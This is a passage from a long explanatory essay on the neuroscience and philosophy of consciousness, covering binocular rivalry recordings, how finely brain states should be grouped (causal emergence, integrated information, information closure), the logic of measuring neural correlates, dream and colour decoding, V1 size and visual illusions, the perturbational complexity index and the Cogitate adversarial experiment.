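The patterns for a visible and a hidden face are similar but not identical, and the researchers recorded from only two regions, so these findings are consistent with supervenience. But they make it harder to claim that a face pattern in temporal cortex is sufficient for seeing that face, even in a healthy, awake animal. Something else has to determine which of the two patterns becomes the experience. As the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni told Hou (2026, *猴子神经信号揭示：眼不见，不代表脑不知*), the study leaves open why the brain becomes conscious of one face and not the other.

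The preprint also doesn't fit well with the earlier rivalry recordings, in which temporal neurons that preferred the hidden image nearly fell silent. Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos, another neuroscientist whom Hou quotes, thinks that older methods missed the switching because researchers recorded one neuron at a time and averaged over many trials. Averaging would hide the switching, but if the longer pattern belongs to the visible face, the average response to that face would still be only about 1.3 times as strong as the response to the hidden one (64 × 1.21 ÷ 59, from the figures above). Neurons that preferred the hidden face would then be far from silent. The choice of images may explain part of the difference, because two faces excite many of the same neurons, whereas a face and a sunburst excite largely different ones. Until someone records both kinds of pair with the new method, it is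 too early to say that temporal cortex always represents what the viewer doesn't see.

### Recordings from people who can report

The monkeys' experience is the least certain part of these studies. Human patients with electrodes in their brains for medical reasons can say what they see while researchers record from their neurons. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2025) reviews this work. Most of it uses the contrastive method, in which researchers present the same stimulus many times and compare trials where the patient reports seeing it with trials where the patient does not.

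The results are mixed. The review describes a test in which a decoder could identify an image's category whether or not the patient had seen the image. It also summarises recordings by Vanhoyland and colleagues (2025) from four patients' lateral occipital cortex, an object-sensitive area. In those recordings, the population's responses revealed the category only for images that the patients reported seeing. The first result shows that the brain can carry information about an image's category without the experience of seeing the image. It doesn't show that the seen and unseen states were alike, because a decoder trained to separate categories can succeed whatever other differences there are between those states.

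In binocular rivalry, researchers could decode the new image from the patients' neuronal firing rates up to 1.5 seconds before the patients reported the switch. In another study, of nine patients, neurons in the medial temporal lobe began to change more than a second before the report. The neural activity may change before the experience does. But rivalry often passes through a mixture of the two images, and a patient may wait until one is clear before pressing the button. An experimenter who paired each moment's firing with the most recent button press would then find one neural pattern going with two experiences, even if the pattern and the experience had changed together.

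## Which level of detail is the right one

Any many-to-one mapping from brain states to experiences becomes one-to-one if we group the brain states by the experience they accompany. Let f be the mapping, and put states x and y in the same group whenever f(x) = f(y). States in the same group then accompany the same experience, and states in different groups accompany different ones. The argument doesn't depend on what brains are like. If we group people by birthday, the groups also map one-to-one to birthdays.

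A one-to-one correspondence is therefore easy to get, but the identity theorist must also describe the groups in neural terms, which is much harder. Suppose that three neurons can each be silent (0) or firing (1), and that two people see only red or green.

| Neural state | First person sees | Second person sees |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | green | red |
| 001 | green | green |
| 010 | green | red |
| 011 | red | green |
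| 100 | green | green |
| 101 | red | red |
| 110 | red | red |
| 111 | red | green |

Grouping by experience gives each person two groups of four states. For the first person, "at least two neurons are firing" describes the red group without mentioning red. A researcher who has tested five of the eight states can use this rule to predict the other three, and the predictions could turn out to be wrong. The second person's red group has no such simple description, so the researcher can only list its states by asking the person about each one. After five tests there are still eight ways to complete the list, and the results give no reason to prefer any of them. With 100 neurons there would be 2^100 states, too many for anyone to test.

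In *From Correlates to Theories of Consciousness*, Gamez asks for physical descriptions that let any observer determine unambiguously whether a structure is present. In an invented example, a neuron's firing rate r and the intensity i of a red light in experience are related by the equation ln(r) = 2i. A rate of 7 spikes a second then corresponds to an intensity of 0.97, and a rate of 20 to 1.5. The equation pairs rates with intensities one-to-one, but each rate groups together many patterns of spikes. Seven spikes can be timed in countless ways within a second, and the equation assigns the same intensity to all of them. A theorist needs some reason to count the spikes and ignore their timing.

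One possible reason to choose a particular level of detail is that its grouping of brain states is stable under the brain's dynamics. Three other proposals each define a quantity and favour the level at which it is largest.

### Causal emergence

In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed looking for the level at which a system's present state makes the most difference to its next one. Hoel's thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), reprints their paper. Their measure is effective information. We imagine setting the system to each of its n states equally often and recording what happens next. Effective information is then

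EI = (1/n) Σₛ D(next state after s ‖ next state overall),

where D compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, by adding up p log₂(p/q). As *Flickering Emergences* explains, the equal weighting imitates an experiment, so that states which happen to be common do not bias the result.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes a family of systems. In the four-state version, which is easy to work out by hand, a system in state 1, 2 or 3 moves to each of those three states with probability 1/3, and a system in state 4 always stays there.

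1. Over all four settings, each state comes next a quarter of the time.
2. After state 1, 2 or 3, each possible next state has probability 1/3 instead of 1/4, so D = log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.
3. After state 4, the next state is certain, so D = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
4. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.
5. Now put states 1, 2 and 3 into one group and leave state 4 on its own. Each group always leads to itself, so D is 1 bit for both, and effective information is 1 bit.

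The grouped description scores 0.19 bits more than the detailed one, a gain that Hoel and colleagues call causal emergence. Grouping the states as {1, 2} and {3, 4} instead lowers the score to 0.08 bits, so the score depends on which states are grouped together. In a larger example, four noisy logic gates score 1.15 bits when described separately and 1.55 bits when suitably combined into two pairs. A different grouping of the gates scores only 0.18 bits, according to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023).

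Grouping states always leaves fewer of them, which tends to lower the score, but it can raise the score by removing noise. This plausibly happens in the brain. A signal arriving at a neuron cannot determine exactly which ions will cross the cell's membrane, because the ions move at random, but it may reliably make the neuron fire.

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the gain comes from changing the weights. He argues that each group's probability should be the sum of the probabilities of the detailed states inside it. In the four-state example, the group {1, 2, 3} should therefore have a weight of 3/4, not 1/2. The grouped description then scores 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed one, so the emergence disappears. In general, if the weights are held fixed, grouping can preserve information about the next state but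 cannot add any.

Defenders reply that the choice of measure does not matter much. *Consilience in Causation* reports causal emergence with more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields, and finds effective information the most conservative of them. But in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) acknowledges that critics have questioned the equal weights and accepts that the 2013 method wrongly singles out one scale. His new measure scores how reliably causes lead to effects and effects identify their causes, relative to the number of states. In the four-state example, grouping raises this score from 0.41 to 1, and the score would still reach 0.81 with Aaronson's weights. The new measure therefore avoids the objection in this case, but it supports a different claim, that the coarse description is more reliable, not that it carries more information.

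Hoel's new version also attributes causation to many scales. In one system of eight states, the score rises step by step as states are merged, until four states with identical behaviour are grouped together. Every step that raises the score counts as a contribution. This may suit a brain organised into neurons, columns and regions, but researchers can no longer use the score to tell which of those scales goes with experience.

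### Integrated information theory's choice of grain

Effective information is also limited as a guide to experience because it adds up across separate systems. Two copies of the four-state system, with nothing passing between them, score 2 bits when we group their states and treat the two copies as one system. Two people in different rooms would likewise have a joint score, although nobody supposes they share an experience.

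IIT deals with this by measuring how far a system works as a whole. Its measure, φₛ, compares how the whole system constrains its own past and future with how it would if cut into independent parts, using the cut that makes the least difference. Two unconnected people, taken as one system, have a φₛ of zero. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) uses φₛ as the criterion for whether the units that matter for experience are synapses, neurons or groups of neurons, and whether a unit's state lasts a millisecond, a tenth of a second or longer. By this criterion, the right units are those that give the system a higher φₛ than any system that overlaps with it, including the same tissue described more finely or more coarsely.

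A researcher builds a coarse unit by specifying its parts, the number of time steps it covers and a rule that turns the history of those parts into one of two states. Three neurons observed over ten steps have 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible histories. The rule might label the unit "on" if at least two neurons ever fire in the same step, and "off" otherwise. Marshall and colleagues allow only two states because, with more, detailed mechanisms inside the unit could add to the coarse level's score. Units in the same system can differ in grain, and they don't have to be averages. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) showed that integrated information can also peak when units are "black boxes", defined only by their inputs and outputs.

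If the theory is right, two histories that leave every unit in the same state correspond to the same experience. But nobody can carry out the search in a brain, because even ten neurons can be grouped into units in 115,975 ways, not counting the choices of timescale and of rules for "on" and "off".

Near ties are a deeper problem. Suppose that a grain of 40 milliseconds scores slightly higher than one of 60, and that a tiny change in one synapse reverses the order. IIT then implies that the units underlying the person's experience change abruptly, although almost nothing in the brain has changed. Marshall and colleagues argue that only the system with the highest score exists as an entity in its own right, and that accepting overlapping systems would count the same causal power twice. This is a reason to select only one system, but it does not explain why a negligible difference in score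 should matter so much to experience.

In *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) looked for a preferred timescale in 13 fruit flies, using an earlier version of the measure. They recorded voltages at 15 sites in each fly's brain, while it was awake and while it was anaesthetised, and analysed the sites in pairs. They had already tested the method on a simulated system whose parts influenced each other after ten time steps, and the measure correctly peaked at ten.

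In the flies, integrated information did not peak at any intermediate timescale. It fell when the researchers compared moments further apart, and rose when they averaged the voltages over longer periods. The ratio of the waking to the anaesthetised values did peak, near 5 milliseconds, but only with the first method. The theory concerns the maximum in the waking brain, not this ratio, so the result gives it little support. The result does not refute the theory either, because pairs of electrodes cannot measure the integrated information of a whole brain.

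### Information closure theory

Acer Chang, Martin Biehl, Yen Yu and Ryota Kanai (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, start from the relation between a system and its surroundings. Let Y be a coarse-grained brain process and E its environment. The process is informationally closed if, for someone who already knows its present state, the environment adds nothing to a prediction of its next state. A process with no connection to the world meets this condition trivially. Chang and colleagues therefore also require the environment to carry information about the process. They combine the two requirements in one quantity,

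I(Yₜ₊₁; Eₜ) − I(Yₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Yₜ).

The first term measures how much information the present environment gives about the next state of the process. The second measures how much of that information is not already in the present state of the process. Three imaginary systems, each facing a lamp, show how the terms work. An observer doesn't know in advance whether the lamp starts on or off, or whether the system does.

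| Lamp | System | First term | Second term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates regularly | Alternates in step with the lamp | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Switches at random | Copies the lamp one step later | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Switches at random | Alternates regularly on its own | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the system in the top row keeps track of the lamp without constant correction. Chang and colleagues propose that conscious processes are like this at certain coarse-grained scales. In their account, the content of an experience is the present state of such a process, and the level of consciousness depends on the degree of closure. Single neurons are noisy and strongly affected by their inputs, whereas the future state of a large population may be largely predictable from its present state. This would explain why people experience objects and scenes but not individual spikes.

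A sudden loud bang is a difficult case for the theory because it determines the brain's next state, but nothing in the present state predicted it. Closure therefore fails just when the experience is vivid. A defender can answer that closure is averaged over many moments, so a few surprises hardly lower it. This is less convincing for someone watching a long run of flashes in random colours, who presumably sees each one clearly. The theory also seems to imply that too many things are conscious, because a watch that keeps good time is closed in this way with respect to the sun. Supporters of the theory could accept that the watch is very slightly conscious, but few other people would.

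Several levels of the same brain may be closed, and different rules may select different levels. In the earlier four-state example, the groups A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4} were closed with respect to the detailed states, because knowing the exact state did not help to predict the next group. Someone looking for a self-contained level could therefore use the groups. But effective information is 0.31 bits for the four states and only 0.12 bits for A and B, so the 2013 rule would select the four states. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats two requirements for a good grouping as separate: the coarse states should follow their own dynamics, and each should be an adequate substitute for the detailed states it summarises.

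### How finely experience divides

All of these rules concern the neural side. Bechtel and Mundale's advice to describe brains and minds at the same grain doesn't help until someone knows the grain of experience, and people's reports measure that only coarsely. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people twelve letters in three rows for a twentieth of a second. They could name only about four. But when a tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. Ned Block takes this as evidence that people experience more detail than they can report. Others think that people experience only vague letter-like shapes until the tone directs their attention. On Block's view, two people who give the same report may have different experiences, so grouping brain states by report would combine states that correspond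 to different experiences.

The grouping result also assumes that if x goes with the same experience as y, and y with the same experience as z, then x goes with the same experience as z. Looking the same does not follow this rule. For example, ten patches of colour might run from red to orange in steps so small that nobody can tell neighbours apart, although everyone can distinguish patches two steps apart. Patch 1 then looks the same as patch 2, and patch 2 the same as patch 3, but patch 1 does not look the same as patch 3. The ten patches therefore can't be sorted into groups so that two patches share a group exactly when they look the same.

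In 1951 the philosopher Nelson Goodman suggested fixing this by counting two colour appearances as identical only if they match exactly the same others. Patch 1 matches patches 1 and 2, while patch 2 matches 1, 2 and 3, so they count as different. By this test all ten patches differ in appearance, even though nobody can see a difference between neighbours. The test puts each patch in exactly one group, but it draws finer distinctions between experiences than any single comparison can reveal. People's answers also vary from one trial to the next, so a researcher has to decide how often two patches must be judged the same to count as matching.

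Experiences may not have sharp boundaries. Someone falling asleep passes through moments when it is unclear whether they are still conscious, and a shade can be neither definitely red nor definitely orange. Chalmers suggests a separate category for ambiguous experiences, but the line between ambiguous and clear experiences can be blurred too. Proponents of IIT insist that every experience is definite, with some contents and not others, which is why they require a single correct grain. If they are wrong about definiteness, groups with fuzzy edges might be correct and not a sign of poor measurement.

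Time is easier to study than colour boundaries. Leung and Tsuchiya note that people can tell apart events separated by tens of milliseconds but not by microseconds, and infer that an experience has a timescale of milliseconds. The evidence does not fully support that inference, because a brief gap may be detectable through its effect on the quality of one longer experience, just as a quick flicker makes a light look rough without the person seeing separate flashes.

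### Five levels of description

Theorists disagree widely about which level of detail matters for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, September 2026), by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, orders the main positions to help judge whether AI systems are conscious. It describes five levels, listed here from coarse to fine.

| Level | What the description keeps | Who thinks consciousness depends on it |
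|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Analytic behaviourists |
| Computational | The algorithm that produces the outputs | Computational functionalists |
| Causal structure | How the physical parts constrain one another | Proponents of IIT |
| Organismic | How a living body regulates and maintains itself | Anil Seth, Antonio Damasio |
| Organism and environment | How the body and its surroundings interact | Alva Noë and other enactivists |

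Many-to-one maps lead from the finest description to coarser ones, discarding first the surroundings, then the work of staying alive, then the physical causes behind the algorithm, and finally the algorithm itself. Chandaria and colleagues define the critical level as the coarsest one that still keeps everything relevant to consciousness. A network with feedback loops and a much larger network without them could carry out the same algorithm. A computational functionalist would put the two in the same group and say they have the same experience. Someone who agrees on every fact about the networks but thinks that causal structure matters would put them in different groups, because the parts of the second network never influence one another in both directions.

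The choice of level strongly affects the verdict. In illustrative estimates for current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how the evidence was read and how much weight each level was given. These estimates are meant to show how much the assumptions matter, not to report a measured range.

One objection is that the choice of five levels is arbitrary, since there are endless intermediate grains. Chandaria and colleagues answer that a level is included only if some serious theory locates consciousness there and the coarser level cannot express what the theory needs. They also concede that only some of the maps lower the resolution, while others draw a smaller boundary around the system, for example by leaving out its surroundings. A more serious limitation for brain research is that choosing a level does not fix the grain within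 it. Two people who agree that causal structure is critical can still disagree about whether to describe it in neurons or columns, or over 5 milliseconds or 50.

### Observations that could separate the rules

Within a single level, the most practical test uses timescale. People differ in how short a gap between two flashes they can detect. Researchers could record from each person's visual cortex, calculate the timescale given by each rule, and only then measure the person's threshold. If one rule's timescales matched the differences between people and the other rules' did not, that would be some evidence for that rule.

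Varying how predictable a stimulus is could test information closure theory against the other two. Researchers could show the same colours in a regular sequence and in a random one. The random sequence makes the environment more informative about the brain's next state, which reduces closure. It doesn't change effective information or φₛ, provided the brain's own mechanisms stay the same. After allowing for attention, the results would favour Chang and colleagues' theory if the colours looked dimmer or less detailed in the random sequence, and count against it if they looked just as vivid.

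A more direct test would again use stimulation, but to produce two patterns of activity that differ at a fine grain and are identical at a coarser one. If a person could reliably feel or see the difference, the coarser grain would be leaving out detail relevant to experience.

This test could never find a difference for a perfectly closed grain. Suppose that a person's coarse brain state, which groups together many detailed states, determines what they say, and that detailed differences within a group never affect which group comes next. Two detailed states in the same group then lead to the same reports with the same probabilities, now and later. Reports could therefore show that people do not need a finer grain to describe their experience, but not that the experience itself has no finer detail.

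## How predictions test a mapping, and how they have fared

Researchers who have recorded both brain states and experiences can always find some way to match them, because any two variables correlate to some degree in a finite sample. A better test is whether the match holds for new recordings. Fink therefore distinguishes two meanings of "neural correlate". The first is a pattern in existing data, such as 200 trials on which a person saw red while a certain group of neurons fired. Critics can question how researchers collected the data, but no later trial can refute the pattern. The second is a hypothesis that neural events with certain features always come with a certain experience, which later trials can refute.

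To form a hypothesis from the data, a researcher has to guess which features matter. On all 200 trials the neurons may have fired rapidly, received feedback from other areas and been the same distance from the left eye. Fink thinks we can probably ignore the distance, but the data alone don't justify this. If the researcher picks rapid firing and feedback, one reliable case where both occur but the person doesn't see red counts against the guess.

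### Four kinds of test

Fink sorts the possible tests by what researchers predict from the brain.

| Test | What researchers predict | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which-Test | Whether a kind of creature can be conscious | Whether fish can feel pain | Nobody can check the answer directly |
| When-Test | Whether a creature is conscious at a given time | Whether a sleeper is dreaming | People may forget an experience or be unable to report it |
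| What-Test | What a person is conscious of | Which objects appear in a dream | Researchers also need a theory of what brain states represent |
| How-Test | How an experience feels or looks | How strongly an illusion affects a particular person | Relations among neural states have to match relations among experiences |

Fish show the problem with Which-Tests. If consciousness requires loops between the thalamus and the cortex, fish cannot feel pain, because they have no cortex. If local feedback among neurons is enough, perhaps they can. To find out which hypothesis is right, we would first need a way of telling whether a fish is in pain.

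Tests of when consciousness is present have gone wrong. Sleep researchers once thought that people dreamed only in REM sleep, so they could treat the differences between REM and other sleep as differences between consciousness and its absence. Then people woken from non-REM sleep also reported dreams, so comparing the two kinds of sleep no longer separated consciousness from its absence.

A failed What-Test is hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher predicts from activity in the visual cortex that a person sees a car, but the person reports a tree. The hypothesis about what makes a content conscious may be wrong, or the researcher may have recorded from the wrong area or misunderstood what the activity represents.

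Fink prefers How-Tests, in which researchers show several people the same thing and use differences between their brains to predict differences in how it looks to them. The participants can be healthy, awake adults looking at clear images, and nobody has to decide what a brain state represents. However, these tests mostly concern differences between experiences, and provide little evidence about the difference between having an experience and having none.

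### From recorded pairs to a correlate

Kleiner (2025), in *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, works out mathematically what recordings can show about a correlate in Chalmers's sense. Each data point pairs an experience with the state of a neural system at the same time, and the order of the trials doesn't matter. "None of the above" counts as one of the experiences, so exactly one applies at every moment.

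Suppose a system has three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and an experiment gives the pairs (red, s₁), (red, s₂), (green, s₂) and (green, s₃). We can test the system as follows:

1. The states recorded with red are s₁ and s₂. Those recorded with green are s₂ and s₃.
2. A state can suffice for red only if it never occurs with another experience. This rules out s₂ and s₃, and leaves s₁.
3. By the same reasoning, only s₃ can suffice for green.
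4. Chalmers's definition requires every state of the system to map to an experience for which it suffices. There is no such experience for s₂.

So this system can't be the correlate of colour experience, at least at this grain. In Kleiner's general version, B(e) is the set of states recorded with experience e, and S(e) is the set of states that can still suffice for e, which are those outside B(e′) for every other experience e′. The system remains a candidate only if the sets S(e) together contain all its states, but here they contain only s₁ and s₃.

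A better instrument might find a physical difference that splits s₂ into a state for red and a state for green, just as it might split state 2 in the earlier table of six brain states.

Suppose the experiment had ended before anyone recorded (green, s₂). The state s₂ would have occurred only with red, and the system would have passed, even though the missing pair could still turn up on the next trial. Kleiner proves that, if the recordings are correct, further data can remove candidates but never add them. Passing therefore shows only that the states could be sufficient.

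To conclude that a system's states are sufficient, researchers need data that include every pair of state and experience that can occur together, a condition Kleiner calls full measure. If a system passes the test, contains no smaller system that passes, and has full measure, it is an NCC. Researchers don't need equally complete data on other systems.

Full measure is hard to achieve. If s₂ occurred with green once in every 100 times, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing it with red 300 times in a row. Researchers can't meet the condition at the level of individual neurons, because there are far too many firing patterns to record. They could come close only by describing the brain coarsely.

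Mistaken reports cause the opposite problem. If a person presses the wrong button on 1% of trials, a state that occurs 200 times has an 87% chance of appearing with the wrong colour at least once. Applied literally, the test would then reject a real correlate. Kleiner therefore adds statistical methods, the simplest of which compares a brain region's average activity between each pair of experiences and selects the smallest region in which every comparison shows a difference.

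That version is a much weaker test. It defines a region's states as its average responses during experiences of red, green and so on, so the researcher has already used the experiences to sort the brain activity. Kleiner acknowledges that the required mapping then holds by assumption. The result also depends on which trials go into the averages. In everyday conditions, nearly every stage of the visual system tracks what a person sees, so an early stage could pass the test. Kleiner recommends varied conditions, which give unsuitable states more chances to occur with the wrong experience. He also describes a way to infer the neural state on each trial without averaging by experience, but has not yet applied it to an experiment.

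### Decoding dreams

Decoders usually predict an experience without any hypothesis about which features of the recording matter. In *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep* (2013), Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues tried this with dreams. Three people slept in an fMRI scanner while the researchers monitored their EEG. When the EEG showed a pattern associated with dreaming, usually two or three minutes after sleep began, the researchers woke the sleeper and asked what they had just seen. Each person gave about 200 dream reports.

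The researchers sorted the objects and scenes in the reports into about 20 categories per person, such as "male" and "car". They then showed the same people, now awake, photographs from each category and trained decoders on the responses of their visual cortex. To predict a dream, they applied these decoders to brain activity from the last nine seconds before the person woke.

A summary in Japanese by Horikawa and Kamitani reports that, for 137 of 405 pairs of categories, a decoder identified which of the two had been in the dream significantly more often than chance. If no decoder worked, about 20 pairs would still pass the usual 5% threshold. Accuracy averaged about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the decoders had to detect each category separately, they succeeded for 18 out of 60, compared with about three expected by chance.

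So dreaming of a car involves some of the same activity as seeing one, although the predictions fell far short of reconstructing the dream. *Reporting dream experience* (2013) describes a much harder test that the philosopher Antti Revonsuo had imagined. Researchers would build a three-dimensional model of a dream from brain activity alone and compare it with a model built from the dreamer's report.

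The decoders also gave high scores to categories related to the ones people reported. Horikawa and Kamitani suggest that objects from these categories may have been in the dream although the dreamer didn't mention them. Alternatively, related categories may produce similar brain activity.

*Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding* (Horikawa and Kamitani, 2017) is a follow-up study of two of the same sleepers. Its decoders were trained on responses to 1,200 photographs from 150 categories, and they estimated visual features of the kind an image-recognition network computes, rather than choosing a category. The researchers compared these estimates with the average features of many categories and identified the dreamed ones more often than chance. This method can make predictions without a separate decoder for each thing a person might dream about.

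Both studies trained their decoders on data from the dreamer's own brain. Fink sees this as a sign that we lack a theory precise enough to read one person's brain with rules learned from another's. Decoders have since become easier to transfer. Paul Scotti and colleagues (2024) trained a model on several people, adapted it to a new person with one hour of scanning, and used it to reconstruct photographs that person was looking at. But the model still needed data from the new person, and the study tested it on perception rather than dreams.

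### Decoding colour across people

Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels (2025) went further with a simpler kind of experience. They predicted which colour a person was seeing with a decoder trained only on other people's responses to colour. To align the brains of the 15 participants, they first mapped which part of each person's visual cortex responded to which part of the visual field. The decoder performed above chance in V1, V2, V3, V4 and LO1, an area further along the visual pathway.

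The relation between colours and brain activity is therefore partly shared across people. The study also suggests that the decoder may have used spatial biases in the responses. Each colour produced stronger responses in some parts of an area's map of the visual field than in others, and these biases differed between areas but were similar across people. A decoder could use them to identify red even if the brain represents red in some other way. Decoding was also above chance in five areas, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone which of them, if any, is the correlate of seeing red.

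### Predicting illusions from the size of V1

A circle surrounded by larger circles looks smaller than an identical circle surrounded by smaller ones. This is the Ebbinghaus illusion, and some people experience it more strongly than others. In 2011, Samuel Schwarzkopf, Chen Song and Geraint Rees measured how strongly 30 people experienced it and the Ponzo illusion, in which distance cues make one of two identical objects look larger. They used fMRI to map each person's V1, whose surface area varies up to threefold between people. People with a smaller V1 experienced both illusions more strongly.

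Fink counts this as a How-Test of the hypothesis that V1 is the correlate of how things are laid out in the visual field. In a small V1, the neurons that respond to neighbouring circles are closer together, so they may interfere with one another more. The prediction comes from an explicit hypothesis about the brain, whereas a trained decoder can succeed without one.

Schwarzkopf and Rees (2013), in *Subjective Size Perception Depends on Central Visual Cortical Magnification in Human V1*, then tested large and small surrounding circles separately, comparing each display with a circle on its own. The area of V1 correlated with the strength of both effects. It did not correlate with how well people could tell the sizes of single circles apart, so people with a small V1 don't seem to experience a stronger illusion merely because they judge size less precisely. But the correlation vanished when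 the researchers estimated the area of V1 from brain anatomy instead of mapping its responses, so a standard anatomical scan would not have been enough to make the prediction.

V1 may not be the only area involved. *Effects of cortical distance on the Ebbinghaus and Delboeuf illusions* (2023) cites evidence that the Ebbinghaus illusion weakens, but does not disappear, when one eye sees the central circle and the other sees the surrounding ones. Many neurons in V1 respond mainly to one eye, so the weakening suggests V1 contributes. The remaining effect could come from later areas that combine signals from both eyes.

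Erhan Genç and colleagues (2015) made a similar prediction about binocular rivalry. In a large display, the image that is taking over often appears in one place first and then spreads like a wave. In people with a larger V1 or V2, the wave took longer to cross the same distance in the visual field, but the size of V3 made no difference. Fink suggests that signals travel at about the same speed in every brain, so they take longer to cross a larger area of cortex. The same group had earlier used the nerve fibres between the left and right V1 to predict how the wave spread from one half of the visual field to the other.

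These predictions could succeed even if V1 is not the correlate. Differences in the lens and pigments of the eye help to predict which wavelength looks pure green to a person, but nobody thinks the lens is the correlate of seeing green. V1 may likewise shape signals that become conscious elsewhere. The size of V1 also stays the same while a person looks at different illusions, so it can't be the state that is sufficient for any particular appearance. Christina Moutsiana and colleagues (2016) studied a property closer to neural activity, and found that errors in judging size correlated with how broadly groups of V1 neurons respond across the visual field. But this is also only a correlation, and it fits the view that later areas estimate size from V1's signals.

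### The complexity index in unresponsive patients

After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Doctors would like to know whether they are conscious, which calls for a When-Test that doesn't depend on behaviour. Adenauer Casali and colleagues (2013) proposed the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which researchers calculate in four steps:

1. They stimulate the cortex with a brief magnetic pulse and record the response with EEG.
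2. They estimate which parts of the cortex responded at each moment, and write 1 for a significant response and 0 for none.
3. They compress the resulting table of ones and zeros in much the same way as a computer compresses a file.
4. They adjust the compressed length for the overall amount of activity, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

A row of sixteen zeros followed by sixteen ones compresses well because a short rule describes it, while an irregular row of the same length does not. In deep sleep, the pulse tends to produce a response that stays in one place or spreads as a uniform wave, so the index is low. In a waking brain, different areas respond in different ways at different times, so the index is high.

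Silvia Casarotto and colleagues (2016) first calibrated the index on 150 people, 102 healthy and 48 with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious, either at the time or after waking. The conscious conditions included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, after which people reported vivid experiences. The unconscious conditions included deep sleep and other anaesthetics, after which they reported no experience. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error.

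The researchers then applied the same cut-off to new patients. The index exceeded it in 36 of 38 patients with small but definite signs of awareness, and in 9 of 43 patients with no such signs. In 13 of the 43, the pulse produced no measurable response.

Those nine patients may be conscious but unable to show it. They couldn't report their experience, so the case for this rests on how well the index worked in people who could. The result doesn't identify a mechanism of consciousness. Ideas from IIT inspired the index, but it isn't the theory's measure of integrated information, and other theories can also predict that conscious brains respond in complex ways. As a mapping, the index sorts an enormous number of brain states into two groups and doesn't describe what the person is experiencing.

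Renzo Comolatti and colleagues (2019) have since published a version that is much faster to calculate. The European Academy of Neurology's 2020 guideline recommends combining bedside examinations with EEG and brain imaging, and classifying a patient by the highest level of consciousness that any of them indicates.

That rule makes sense because a negative result is often weak evidence that a patient didn't understand a request. Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024) asked patients to imagine or attempt an action, such as opening and closing a hand, and looked for a matching response with fMRI or EEG. They found a response in 60 of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, but in only 43 of 112 patients who visibly followed commands. When a response does appear, it is good evidence that the patient understood the request.

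### The Cogitate experiment

Many theories of consciousness have support from experiments that their own proponents designed. The Cogitate consortium tried to avoid this by having supporters of two rival theories agree in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

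One of the theories was IIT, whose supporters expect the physical basis of consciousness to be mainly at the back of the cortex. The other was global neuronal workspace theory, according to which a content becomes conscious when a widespread network broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. The prefrontal cortex, at the front, is an important part of that network. The central claims of both theories are abstract and hard to test, so the experiment tested their claims about brain areas.

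Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had fMRI, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields), and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. They all saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, in three orientations and for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They looked out for two rare targets. When these were a particular face and a particular object, for example, the other faces and objects were relevant to the task, but the letters and shapes were not.

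| Question | Prediction from IIT | Prediction from workspace theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers decode what a person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex | Also in prefrontal cortex | Category in both, but orientation reliably only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the experience | A brief burst when a picture appears and another when it goes | Some lasting activity at the back, but no predicted second burst at the front |
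| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Prefrontal and category-selective areas, briefly | The measure chosen in advance supported neither theory |

Ferrante and colleagues trained a decoder to distinguish faces from objects using brain responses to pictures that were irrelevant to the participants' task. They tested it on responses to relevant pictures, so the task can't easily explain its accuracy. With electrodes, the decoder was more than 95% accurate at the back of the cortex and about 70% accurate in prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. With fMRI, the figures were about 75% and 60%.

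The direction a face was turned was harder to decode from prefrontal cortex than from the back of the brain. With three possible directions, guessing would be right 33% of the time. At the back, decoders reached about 95% accuracy with electrodes and 75% with MEG, both after averaging small groups of trials, and about 45% with fMRI. In prefrontal cortex, they failed with electrodes and fMRI and reached 35% with MEG. That MEG result may reflect signals leaking from areas further back.

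The results on timing were also mixed. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture, as IIT's supporters had predicted. But these 25 included only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, while the face was still in view. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the predicted pair of bursts. A later, exploratory analysis found one electrode with two bursts, but they came too early.

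The most direct challenge to IIT was the lack of lasting synchrony among areas at the back of the cortex. This evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because one of the connectivity analyses had only 12 electrodes in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. Another exploratory analysis found brief links between prefrontal cortex and the areas selective for faces and objects, as workspace theorists would expect.

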